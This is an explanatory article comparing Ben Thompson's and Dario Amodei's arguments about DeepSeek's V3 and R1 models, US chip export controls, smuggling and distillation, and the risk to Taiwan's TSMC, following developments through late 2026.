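# Ben Thompson's Response to Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Chip Export Controls

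## Amodei's essay and where Thompson responded to it

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Companies need these chips in large numbers to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with models that came close to the best American ones at a far lower reported cost. Some observers concluded that the restrictions had failed, while others concluded that the US needed stricter ones.

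Dario Amodei took the second view. He is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and he earlier led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, according to Willison (2025) in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a blog post named after Amodei's essay. Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a newsletter on technology and business that John Collison, in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, describes as the one "everyone in tech reads". Thompson has lived in Taipei off and on for more than two decades, which is relevant because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

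Thompson agrees with much of Amodei's view. He thinks AI may become very powerful and that DeepSeek would do even better with more chips. But he wants the US to end its chip controls, the restrictions on selling AI chips to China that he calls the "chip ban", and to tighten its separate equipment controls, which limit China's access to the machines that make chips.

### DeepSeek's two models

DeepSeek released V3, a language model, in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, but a design called mixture of experts lets it use only 37 billion of them for each word fragment. DeepSeek had also found a way to compress what a model holds in memory about the text it has already processed, which makes the model cheaper to run. Thompson explained both techniques in Stratechery's *DeepSeek FAQ*. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training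 run at $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research.

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, a few weeks after V3, as Decoder's *DeepSeek, Stargate, and the new AI arms race* recounts. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek first tried to produce this behavior through reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model for good results without showing it how to reach them. The researchers gave V3's base model problems in math, code and logic, and rewarded it for right answers and for using a format that included a written thinking process. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's first-attempt score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so for R1 the researchers started with a small set of worked examples before applying reinforcement learning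 again. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and DeepSeek released it with open weights, meaning anyone could download its parameters and run it.

DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's App Store, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia lost 17% of its market value. Thompson, writing that day, thought three things had frightened people: China had caught up with the leading American laboratories when many assumed it was weak at software, V3 had cost very little to train, and DeepSeek had done this despite the chip controls. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because he thought companies respond to cheaper training by training bigger models. Thompson expected something similar in the long run, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently.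 But he thought investors had some reason to worry, because DeepSeek had shown that careful engineering could partly replace buying more Nvidia hardware.

### The chip controls in January 2025

Thompson traces the "chip ban" back to US action against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, and he counts President Trump's 2020 decision to bar Huawei from TSMC's chips as a later step. In October 2022, the Biden administration issued the rules that mattered for DeepSeek. They covered Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for training AI models, so Nvidia could never legally sell it in China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, which it could legally sell there until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. In January 2025, Nvidia could still sell Chinese customers the H20, a further weakened chip that is less efficient for training models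 and better suited to running them.

A Chinese company could therefore have legally built up a large stock of good Nvidia chips by buying H800s before the cutoff and H20s afterwards. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) favored the controls but listed slow updates, which had given Chinese buyers time to stockpile, among their main defects. Like Amodei, it called for the US to restrict the H20.

Thompson blames the expansion of the export rules on the shock of officials in Washington at a Huawei phone. The Mate 60 Pro, which Huawei announced in September 2023, contained an advanced chip from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Thompson had expected SMIC to manage this with its existing machines, but the officials had not. The expansion ended with the Biden administration moving chip sales to a permission-based system. He saw the same pattern in the reaction to DeepSeek, with people who had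 missed the technical details overreacting to the result.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei published his essay on 29 January 2025. A few weeks earlier, he and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, had called for stronger chip controls in an op-ed. In the essay, Amodei considered whether DeepSeek had undermined that case and argued in five steps that it had not.

1. **Costs fall on a steady trend.** Spending more on training produces smoothly better models. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. New techniques shift this curve, so that an improvement that doubles efficiency buys the 40% result for $5 million. His team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone were worth a factor of about 1.68 a year, and he guesses that the figure is now nearer 4. On that trend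 a much cheaper model was due around the end of 2024, and he thinks V3 was at best on schedule. The new thing was that a Chinese company got there first.

2. **Companies spend the savings on better models.** A more intelligent model is worth so much that a laboratory which learns to train at half the price will keep its budget and train something smarter. Amodei expected American and Chinese laboratories alike to put DeepSeek's methods into training runs costing billions of dollars.

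3. **Very powerful AI needs millions of chips.** By this he means AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". He put the cost at tens of billions of dollars or more and thought it most likely to arrive in 2026-2027.

4. **Only well-enforced controls can keep that many chips from China.** DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1 billion. Amodei grants that smugglers can hide a trade of that size. He doubts that they could hide one of $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and he points out that a million chips are physically hard to move in secret.

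5. **So DeepSeek strengthens the case for the controls.** Its engineers are talented and China is a serious competitor. If a given chip now yields more capability than before, Amodei sees that as no reason at all to start selling China more of them.

Amodei sees the stakes as whether China will also have AI of this kind or only the US and its allies will. He objects to the Chinese government gaining military dominance, but he does not treat DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and he says in a footnote that he wants everyone to share in AI's medical and scientific benefits. He sets aside reports that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of Western ones and takes the company at its word about its methods.

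Amodei's argument depends most on the fourth step. Thompson's own expectations about demand for AI are consistent with the first two. But for the controls to be decisive, smuggling has to stay small and China's own chipmakers have to fall well short, and Amodei discusses the chipmakers only in a footnote. There he quotes his op-ed with Pottinger, in which they wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips are much less capable than Nvidia's and that China may not be able to make enough of them. Amodei also doesn't discuss what China might do in response to being shut out. He never mentions Taiwan in the essay, an omission that would be central to Thompson's main objection.

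Many people disagreed with Amodei at the time for other reasons. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published by Brookings on the same day as his essay, reached the opposite conclusion, that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

### Thompson's texts in order

Thompson made his case in four Stratechery articles, none of which quotes Amodei's essay or mentions it by title. Whether they count as a "response" to it depends partly on when each was published.

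The *DeepSeek FAQ* appeared on 27 January, two days before Amodei's essay, so it can only show what Thompson already believed. He began by arguing, much as Amodei soon would, that the American lead in software was evaporating and nobody can embargo know-how, but the US can withhold chips because they are physical objects, so the controls might now matter more. He called this the easiest argument to make. But he also wrote that earlier rounds of the controls seemed to have led directly to DeepSeek's innovations, and that he disliked a policy of "denial of innovation in the past" when the US could be competing on new work. He did not ask the US to drop the controls.

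Thompson discussed the subject the same day on Sharp Tech, the podcast he hosts with Andrew Sharp. The episode, *72 Hours of DeepSeek Hysteria, What DeepSeek Means for Big Tech* (2025), also came before Amodei's essay, and its description includes "the future of export controls on semiconductors".

The earliest sign of Thompson engaging with Amodei's essay is the next episode, Sharp Tech's *The End of DeepSeek Week* (2025), which came out on 30 January and runs for an hour and a quarter. The show notes on Sharp Tech's podcast page link to Amodei's essay by title and mention follow-up thoughts on "Monday's export control discussion". Most of the episode went to listeners' questions about other topics, such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and the future demand for computing power. Andrew Sharp writes in *The World Discovers DeepSeek* that the two hosts reached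 export controls at the end and left some questions "unresolved". The podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript of the Sharp Tech episode, but its public page shows only the description. The published descriptions make it very likely that the hosts discussed the essay the day after it appeared, but they don't show which parts Thompson accepted.

Thompson also writes updates for paying subscribers, and one of those could contain a fuller reply, though this seems unlikely from the public summaries. Stratechery's *DeepSeek* page, which collects his posts on the company, lists nothing between an update from 28 January, the day before the essay, and an article from late February. His other updates in the days after the essay dealt mainly with company earnings, and he does not mention Amodei in any of the summaries. The full updates could still contain a passing remark.

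By 25 February, Thompson's position had hardened. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he called on the US to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and to let Huawei manufacture at TSMC, while closing the loopholes in the equipment controls. His main reason was Taiwan's safety. He also wrote that DeepSeek's success should make people reconsider how feasible it is to cut China off from AI, which directly contradicts Amodei's fourth step. But he attributed the policy to the Biden administration without mentioning Amodei.

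Thompson was less sure of the proposal than the article might suggest. In his summary of *More Chip Curbs?*, a subscriber update published soon afterwards, he conceded that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake" and asked people who want more restrictions to admit that they could be wrong too. The show notes for the Sharp China episode *Xi Jinping and China's Tech Companies* describe an extended debate on the ban between Thompson and Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter about China.

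Thompson explicitly disagreed with Amodei on chips in January 2026, after the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* opens with that remark, and Thompson writes there that the recommendations in his February 2025 article "run counter to Amodei". This is the best reason to read the earlier article as an answer to Amodei's position, but it doesn't show that Thompson wrote the article with Amodei's essay in mind.

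That same week, in Sharp Tech's *A Call to Action for TSMC's AI Customers, Wall Street's Netflix Anxiety* (2026), Thompson told Sharp that he searches every article or comment from Amodei on chip exports for the word "Taiwan" and finds nothing. Taken literally, that includes the 2025 essay, which does not contain the word.

Thompson returned to the dispute on 2 March 2026 in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. John Gruber (2026), who hosts another podcast with him, quoted the column the same day. Thompson was responding to a different dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. He extended his complaint about chips to Amodei's judgment on national security generally. Of the four articles, this one contains his most direct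 criticism of Amodei on chip controls, though the statement he quotes is again the one Amodei made at Davos, a year after the essay.

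## Whether DeepSeek showed the chip controls working or failing

Amodei and Thompson described DeepSeek's models in much the same way. Both pointed out that the $5.576 million covered only V3's final training run. Both thought V3 contained more important engineering than R1, though Thompson traced much of it to V2. Neither thought DeepSeek had taken the lead. In Stratechery's *DeepSeek FAQ*, Thompson noted that OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, a far more powerful reasoning model, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat V3 on many tests. Both also expected DeepSeek to do better with more chips. This is partly why Thompson could grant that the controls might matter more as the American lead in software shrank.

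Thompson thought the chip controls had pushed DeepSeek into its innovations. Amodei thought they had little to do with the innovations and were starting to serve their real purpose, which was to stop China from getting millions of chips. The controls could have changed how DeepSeek's engineers worked, limited what China could build, or done both.

### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nearly all of that time went to the main stage of training, in which 2,048 chips processed 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) in under two months.

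Thompson said the burden of proof was on people who doubted DeepSeek's number. By his count, V3 needs about 333 billion operations per token, though DeepSeek's engineers later gave a figure of 250 billion. He calculated that 2,048 H800s can perform 3.97 billion billion operations a second. On his figures, training at full speed would take about 700,000 chip-hours, a quarter of what DeepSeek reported. Real training runs well below full speed, so the reported total is plausible. Amodei also took it at face value, but noted that outsiders can check the size of the model and not the number of tokens.

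Amodei objected to the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he wrote, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He reasoned that if the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should have been three to four times cheaper to train by around the end of 2024. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of its quality needed only half the spending. He multiplied four by two and concluded that V3 would be on trend if it cost eight times less than American models from a year before.

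V3 was exactly on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, eight times as much as V3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper and fell short of the trend. This is why Amodei called DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

The calculation depends heavily on his own estimates. At his team's older rate of 1.68, which covers algorithms alone, the predicted saving would be only about 3.4 times, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. The factor of two is his judgment of a competitor's model. His one outside check is that Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark and cost customers about a tenth as much. He is probably right that V3 was not a major break with the past. But a trend in costs can't explain why a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings, and Thompson offered an explanation for that.

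### How DeepSeek worked around the H800

V3's mixture-of-experts design has sets of 256 "experts", and the model sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, so the chips had to exchange data constantly, which was the H800's weakness. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explain that the links between H800s in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900 because of the US rules. Thompson calls this a lack of memory bandwidth, but the limit was on bandwidth between chips. With experts spread over several servers, communication could take about as much time as computation.

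DeepSeek's engineers assigned 20 of each H800 chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, giving up about 15% of the units that could have been calculating. Thompson said that CUDA, Nvidia's standard programming software, does not allow this, and that the engineers had to write instructions in PTX, a much lower-level language. He called it "an insane level of optimization" that made sense only on H800s. He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and skipped most of this work, just as American laboratories had skipped it because buying more from Nvidia was easier. He concluded that the controls had led to the innovations. Because the innovations are know-how, DeepSeek could also apply them to other chips, including Huawei's Ascend line.

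Amodei wrote that the controls were "not the main factor" in DeepSeek's results, which he credited to very talented engineers. He didn't think DeepSeek was much shorter of chips than the major American companies, because he guessed that its reported 50,000 put it within a factor of two or three of them.

Zhao and colleagues support Thompson on part of the design. They avoided one common way of splitting calculations between chips during training because it worked badly over the H800's slow links. They used a scheduling method called DualPipe to move data while the chips were calculating. They also changed the model itself, restricting each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce the data sent between servers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek removed this restriction from its next major model. The removal suggests that the restriction was a concession to the hardware.

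Thompson overstated the case when he wrote that "all of the decisions" in V3's design made sense only on the H800. According to the technical report, DualPipe is more efficient even where communication is not a heavy burden. The four-server limit reduces traffic between servers, while the H800's weakness was in traffic within each server, so the limit would probably have helped on H100s too.

The largest savings have even less to do with the H800. V3's mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters for each token, so training takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters. V3 also compresses what it stores in memory to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with Llama's 516. DeepSeek had introduced both techniques in V2, and Zhao and colleagues justify them as ways to reduce cost and memory use, which matter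 on any chip. Amodei singles out the same two advances.

Amodei therefore seems right about the main factor, though he understates how much the controls shaped the engineering. Mixture of experts saves money only if the chips can exchange data fast enough, and DeepSeek would have lost some of the benefit without its workarounds.

### DeepSeek's chips and the limits of smuggling

The figure of 50,000 chips comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *DeepSeek Debates* breaks it down into about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and the rest H20s. Some people took the total to mean 50,000 H100s. Thompson corrected this, and so did Amodei, who had made the same mistake in interviews.

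Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, while the H800s had probably arrived before the October 2023 ban and the H20s were legal. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. Thompson thought DeepSeek had probably trained V3 on legal chips. But his statement that the controls did not cover H800s was out of date, since the ban was over a year old when DeepSeek trained V3.

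Amodei said this mixture showed the controls "working and adapting", because without them DeepSeek would own only H100s. That is a reasonable inference about the H800s and H20s, but the H100s are less reassuring. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek alone had obtained enough of these banned chips for almost five clusters the size of the one that trained V3.

Amodei answered that smugglers would not be able to supply enough chips. His figures imply a price of about $20,000 a chip. At that price, the $10 billion of trade that he thought would be hard to hide would buy half a million chips. The "millions" of chips that he thought very powerful AI would need would cost at least $20 billion.

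Smuggling continued. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was passing them to China, and said he had not believed this of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer senators asked him about.

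Huang's admission is compatible with Amodei's argument, since Amodei assumed some smuggling and his argument depended on the amount staying small. But the admission makes Amodei's confidence that the US was closing the loopholes look premature.

Remote access is a bigger problem for Amodei. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips never have to enter China, so the difficulty of smuggling a million of them is irrelevant. Amodei's essay does not address remote access.

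### Whether the controls limited what China could build

The best evidence that the controls were working comes from DeepSeek itself. Zhao and colleagues designed a network for V3 that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but wrote that they had installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the American controls, but very likely meant mainly those.

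A year after V3, DeepSeek was still short of compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with the leading closed models, to less training compute, and DeepSeek planned to use more. The largest V4 model did use more, but not on the scale of the multibillion-dollar training runs Amodei predicted. It has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying these numbers gives a rough measure of computation, by which V4's main training stage was only about three times as large as V3's. A shortage of money or a preference for efficiency could explain some of this restraint.

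This evidence contradicts Amodei's remark that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies. Thompson was right that DeepSeek faced a real shortage, but that shortage also supports Amodei's policy, because it means the controls were at least partly constraining Chinese companies, as their supporters wanted.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. Amodei judged V3 to be near the level of American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated China's overall lag at three to twelve months, according to a Chinese summary by Huxiu (2026).

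Bloomberg Intelligence instead measured the gap in test performance and found a record low of 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, gave a figure of about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages can shrink simply because the leading models are running out of questions to get right, so the estimates in months are probably a better guide. The estimates in months don't show the gap widening over the period, which favors Thompson's doubt, from February 2025, that the US could cut China off from AI.

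### Distillation

A small gap between models doesn't prove that China has enough chips, because distillation can also narrow the gap. In January 2025 Thompson thought it would be "odd" if DeepSeek had not distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He noted that only cutting off access could stop distillation, so the leading labs were paying for advances that others then used.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

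If the official is right, Chinese companies have been making up for missing chips by using the output of American models. The chip controls could then be severely limiting China's computing power even though its models remain close to American ones. But denying China chips would not be enough to keep it well behind, which would weaken Amodei's claim that the controls are the most important factor in whether China matches the US. It would also weaken Thompson's account of V3, because some of the model's quality at such a low price would have come from American models and not from clever use of the H800.

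### Huawei's chips

In January 2025 Amodei expected that China's own chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". His prediction has held up so far on quality. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027, and still trailed Nvidia's best products. China also has trouble making high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet produces it in volume, though Huawei ships its own version without naming who makes it.

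Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026). He was relying on Huawei's own data, and Huawei had an advantage there because the US restricts Nvidia, its main rival.

Later work supports Thompson's prediction that DeepSeek's methods would carry over to Huawei's Ascend chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) analyzes how DeepSeek's models suit a large Huawei system, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers further training of the V4 models on Ascend hardware. This work doesn't yet show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for the main stage of training, which took up nearly all of V3's chip time.

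### Amodei's forecast in December 2026

Amodei thought very powerful AI would most likely arrive in 2026-2027, and nearly half of that period has passed. AI has advanced very quickly, and his forecast looks less far-fetched than it did, but no company has yet released a system that clearly fits his description.

Amodei expected that by then the world would be either "bipolar", with China also having millions of chips and AI of this kind, or "unipolar", with only the US and its allies having them. Neither describes December 2026 well, because Chinese companies are short of the best chips but their models are only months behind the best.

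Amodei could fairly reply that nobody has tried the policy he asked for. He wanted well-enforced controls, but smuggling continued and the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. Thompson could answer that four years of leaks suggest the controls are hard to enforce.

The next year should be a better test. Amodei expected the gap in computing power to widen greatly with the next generation of clusters, and the US is now trying to restrict distillation as well. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the export controls and the distillation crackdown. If that happens, Amodei's case will look stronger than it did when V4 came out.

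## Whether denying China chips makes the United States safer

Amodei thinks the United States would be safer if the chip controls kept Chinese AI well behind. Thompson thinks it might be in more danger, because China could respond by destroying the factories that the American AI industry depends on.

### Amodei's case for a unipolar world

Amodei doesn't expect a bipolar world, in which both countries have very powerful AI, to stay balanced. Even if their AI were equally good, he wrote, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. He thought this, combined with China's large industrial base, could give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

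Amodei was unsure how long a unipolar world would last, but he raised the possibility that a temporary lead could become a durable one. AI systems can eventually help make better AI systems, so the country that gets there first may also improve fastest. He also distrusts the Chinese government, which he considers authoritarian and aggressive abroad, and he expects it to behave worse if it matches the US in AI.

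Amodei wants to deny China military dominance but not AI's other benefits. He explained how this might work in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. American companies could keep their models on their own servers and rent access to Chinese users who want to develop drugs or produce energy more efficiently. The companies would block anyone who asked how to build a hydrogen bomb or find nuclear submarines.

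In the same interview, Amodei gave AI safety as a second reason for wanting a lead. If the US and China are level, he argued, neither will risk slowing down. If the US is two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe. He thought two years was the largest lead the US could get. After that it would have to work out some kind of international governance with China, and he wanted it to negotiate from strength. "The plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries," he said. This is a more modest goal than the "commanding and long-lasting lead" he had described in the essay.

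### Thompson's argument about Taiwan

TSMC has its headquarters, its research and its most advanced factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. It makes some chips in Arizona, but Thompson noted in a January 2026 Stratechery article on TSMC that those still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and the ones Google and Amazon design, so American AI companies have no good substitute for it.

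Thompson thinks TSMC used to help protect Taiwan because China also needed its chips, and a war would probably have destroyed its factories. He warned in 2020, when the US barred Huawei from using TSMC, that cutting China off would weaken this protection. By February 2025, he had concluded in a Stratechery article on chips and Taiwan that the US had reduced China's dependence on Taiwan while increasing its own.

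The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, compares Amodei's and Thompson's positions in its brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* and distinguishes two effects of the controls. First, if Chinese companies can't buy TSMC's products, they lose less if a war stops production. Second, the controls encourage China to build its own advanced factories, and once it has them, the US may be unable to restore China's old dependence by lifting the controls.

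Thompson believes China has held off from moving against Taiwan partly because its military and industrial position improves every year, so it gains by waiting. He argues that this would change if the US were close to having AI that mattered in war and China could not get it. China would then do better to act early, before the American advantage became overwhelming.

Thompson pointed out that China would not need to invade Taiwan to destroy TSMC, because missiles alone could do it. In his March 2026 Stratechery column on Anthropic, he wrote that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, destroying TSMC would be "game theory optimal" for a China that can't have such AI itself. He complained that Amodei "consistently fails to acknowledge" this risk.

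Thompson can accept Amodei's forecast and still make this argument about Taiwan. The ICLE brief treats timing as the most important issue between them: if very powerful AI is two or three years away, the controls could give the US a real advantage, but if it is ten years away, China will probably have learned to make its own chips. A shorter timeline also increases the danger to Taiwan, however, because China's motive to strike is stronger the sooner the US gets decisive AI and the more decisive that AI is.

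### A simple model of China's choice

Neither man puts the argument as a formula, but a simple inequality, which is not theirs, makes it easier to examine. China strikes TSMC if

A > W + V

where A is the US advantage that a strike would remove, W is what the war would cost China, and V is the value that China gets from TSMC. The policies under discussion mainly change A and V.

| Policy | A: US advantage a strike would remove | V: value China gets from TSMC |
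|---|---|---|
| Chip controls (Amodei) | Rises, if the controls work | Falls |
| Selling China Nvidia chips and letting Huawei use TSMC (Thompson) | Falls | Rises |
| Equipment controls (both) | Rises, if China can't buy chips either | Rises, if China can buy from TSMC |
| More chip factories in the US (Thompson) | Falls | Changes little |

Equipment controls keep China's own chip factories backward, which makes China depend more on TSMC if it can buy chips there. If it can't, the controls only leave it further behind. Amodei's combination of chip and equipment controls is therefore the policy most likely to make a strike attractive.

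But Thompson probably overestimates A. He wrote that China could make sure nobody has AI, but a strike on TSMC would only stop the supply of new chips, and American data centers would keep running. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in favor of tight controls, cited an estimate that the US would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If that is roughly right, American companies are already getting as many chips as Amodei thought very powerful AI would need. Destroying TSMC now could therefore preserve an American lead.

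The US would also have other manufacturers. Thompson had written that Intel was only a few years behind TSMC, and that the older kinds of chips used in cars and refrigerators would be harder to replace. A strike would still do enormous damage, and an AI industry that couldn't replace or add chips would eventually fall behind. But a strike would help China most if it came early, before the US had built up a large stock of chips.

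### Thompson's proposal

Thompson warned that his February 2025 proposal included ideas he found "distasteful, against my principles, and even downright dangerous". It had four main parts:

- Sell Chinese companies Nvidia's best chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek would then have less reason to help Huawei develop an alternative to Nvidia's chips and software.
- Let Huawei and other Chinese companies manufacture at TSMC. Huawei would still use SMIC, but it would order less there and have less need to help SMIC catch up.
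- Close the loopholes in the equipment controls. SMIC's best manufacturing process depends almost entirely on Western machines, so this would hold it back and keep TSMC's chips attractive.
- Subsidize manufacturing in the US, including factories for older chips that no company would otherwise build there. The government would also find Intel's factories enough customers to compete with TSMC, for example by subsidizing Nvidia chips made there.

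Thompson suggested offering China chips as part of a broader agreement. He also saw China's dependence on Taiwan as a temporary protection while the US built up its own manufacturing. That could take a long time. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build. Thompson also doubted that American companies would pay to insure themselves against a war that might never happen, and thought a chip shortage was more likely to push them towards Intel or Samsung.

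Thompson therefore favors denying China the equipment to make advanced chips, rather than the chips themselves, so that it has to buy them. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Thompson accepts that tighter equipment controls might push China to develop its own machines, but he considers the risk worth taking.

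Thompson is candid about the drawbacks of selling chips to China. He wrote in 2025 that it would "without question, unleash China in terms of AI". In March 2026 he admitted that his policy would probably bring Chinese autonomous weapons "much sooner", and he said the US would need to develop such weapons too. By then he may have wanted to sell China less. According to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview he gave that month, he proposed selling chips "a generation or two behind" the best, but he still thought Chinese companies should be able to use TSMC.

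### The H200 decision

Thompson got part of what he wanted in December 2025. President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

The Commerce Department issued the rule on 13 January 2026. The default had been to refuse such sales, but officials would now consider each application separately. According to Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026), an outside laboratory had to test the chips, and China could receive no more than half as many as Nvidia sold to American customers. Reuters also reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, worth over $54 billion. Delivering them all would have given China the "millions" of chips that Amodei wanted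 to keep from it.

A week later in Davos, Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and called it "crazy", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He thought the US was several years ahead in chips and would be giving away some of that lead.

Thompson called the approval "a good thing". He objected that Amodei's comparison to nuclear weapons left out Taiwan. The US was briefly the only country with nuclear weapons, he argued, but a monopoly on advanced AI would depend on factories there that China can easily hit. The comparison is also loose because an H200 has many peaceful uses and China already had capable AI. Thompson later used the same analogy against Anthropic in his column about its dispute with the US military.

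Hardly any of the H200 chips reached China. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy them, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that Nvidia had still shipped none.

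Shipments had begun by the quarter that ended on 26 July but made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia reported total revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter, so the H200 sales must have been worth less than about $1 billion. The orders that Reuters described imply a price of about $27,000 a chip, which would mean Nvidia shipped fewer than 36,000 H200s to China that quarter, under 2% of what Chinese companies had ordered. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center chips in China in its forecast for the quarter after October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

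Nvidia can still apply to sell H200s in China, but the US has tightened other rules. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued restrictions on selling AI chips to overseas data centers and began requiring licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The administration also moved to restrict remote use of American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Amodei had told ChinaTalk that remote use worried him less than exports because the US could end it instantly, but that the US would eventually have to stop it at scale.

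### Objections to selling China chips

The H200 sales went badly for Thompson's policy, largely because Beijing did not want the sales. In January, Chinese officials reportedly asked companies to pause their orders while the government considered requiring that a certain share of the chips they bought be Chinese, according to eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*. Nvidia later said Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its American licenses covered.

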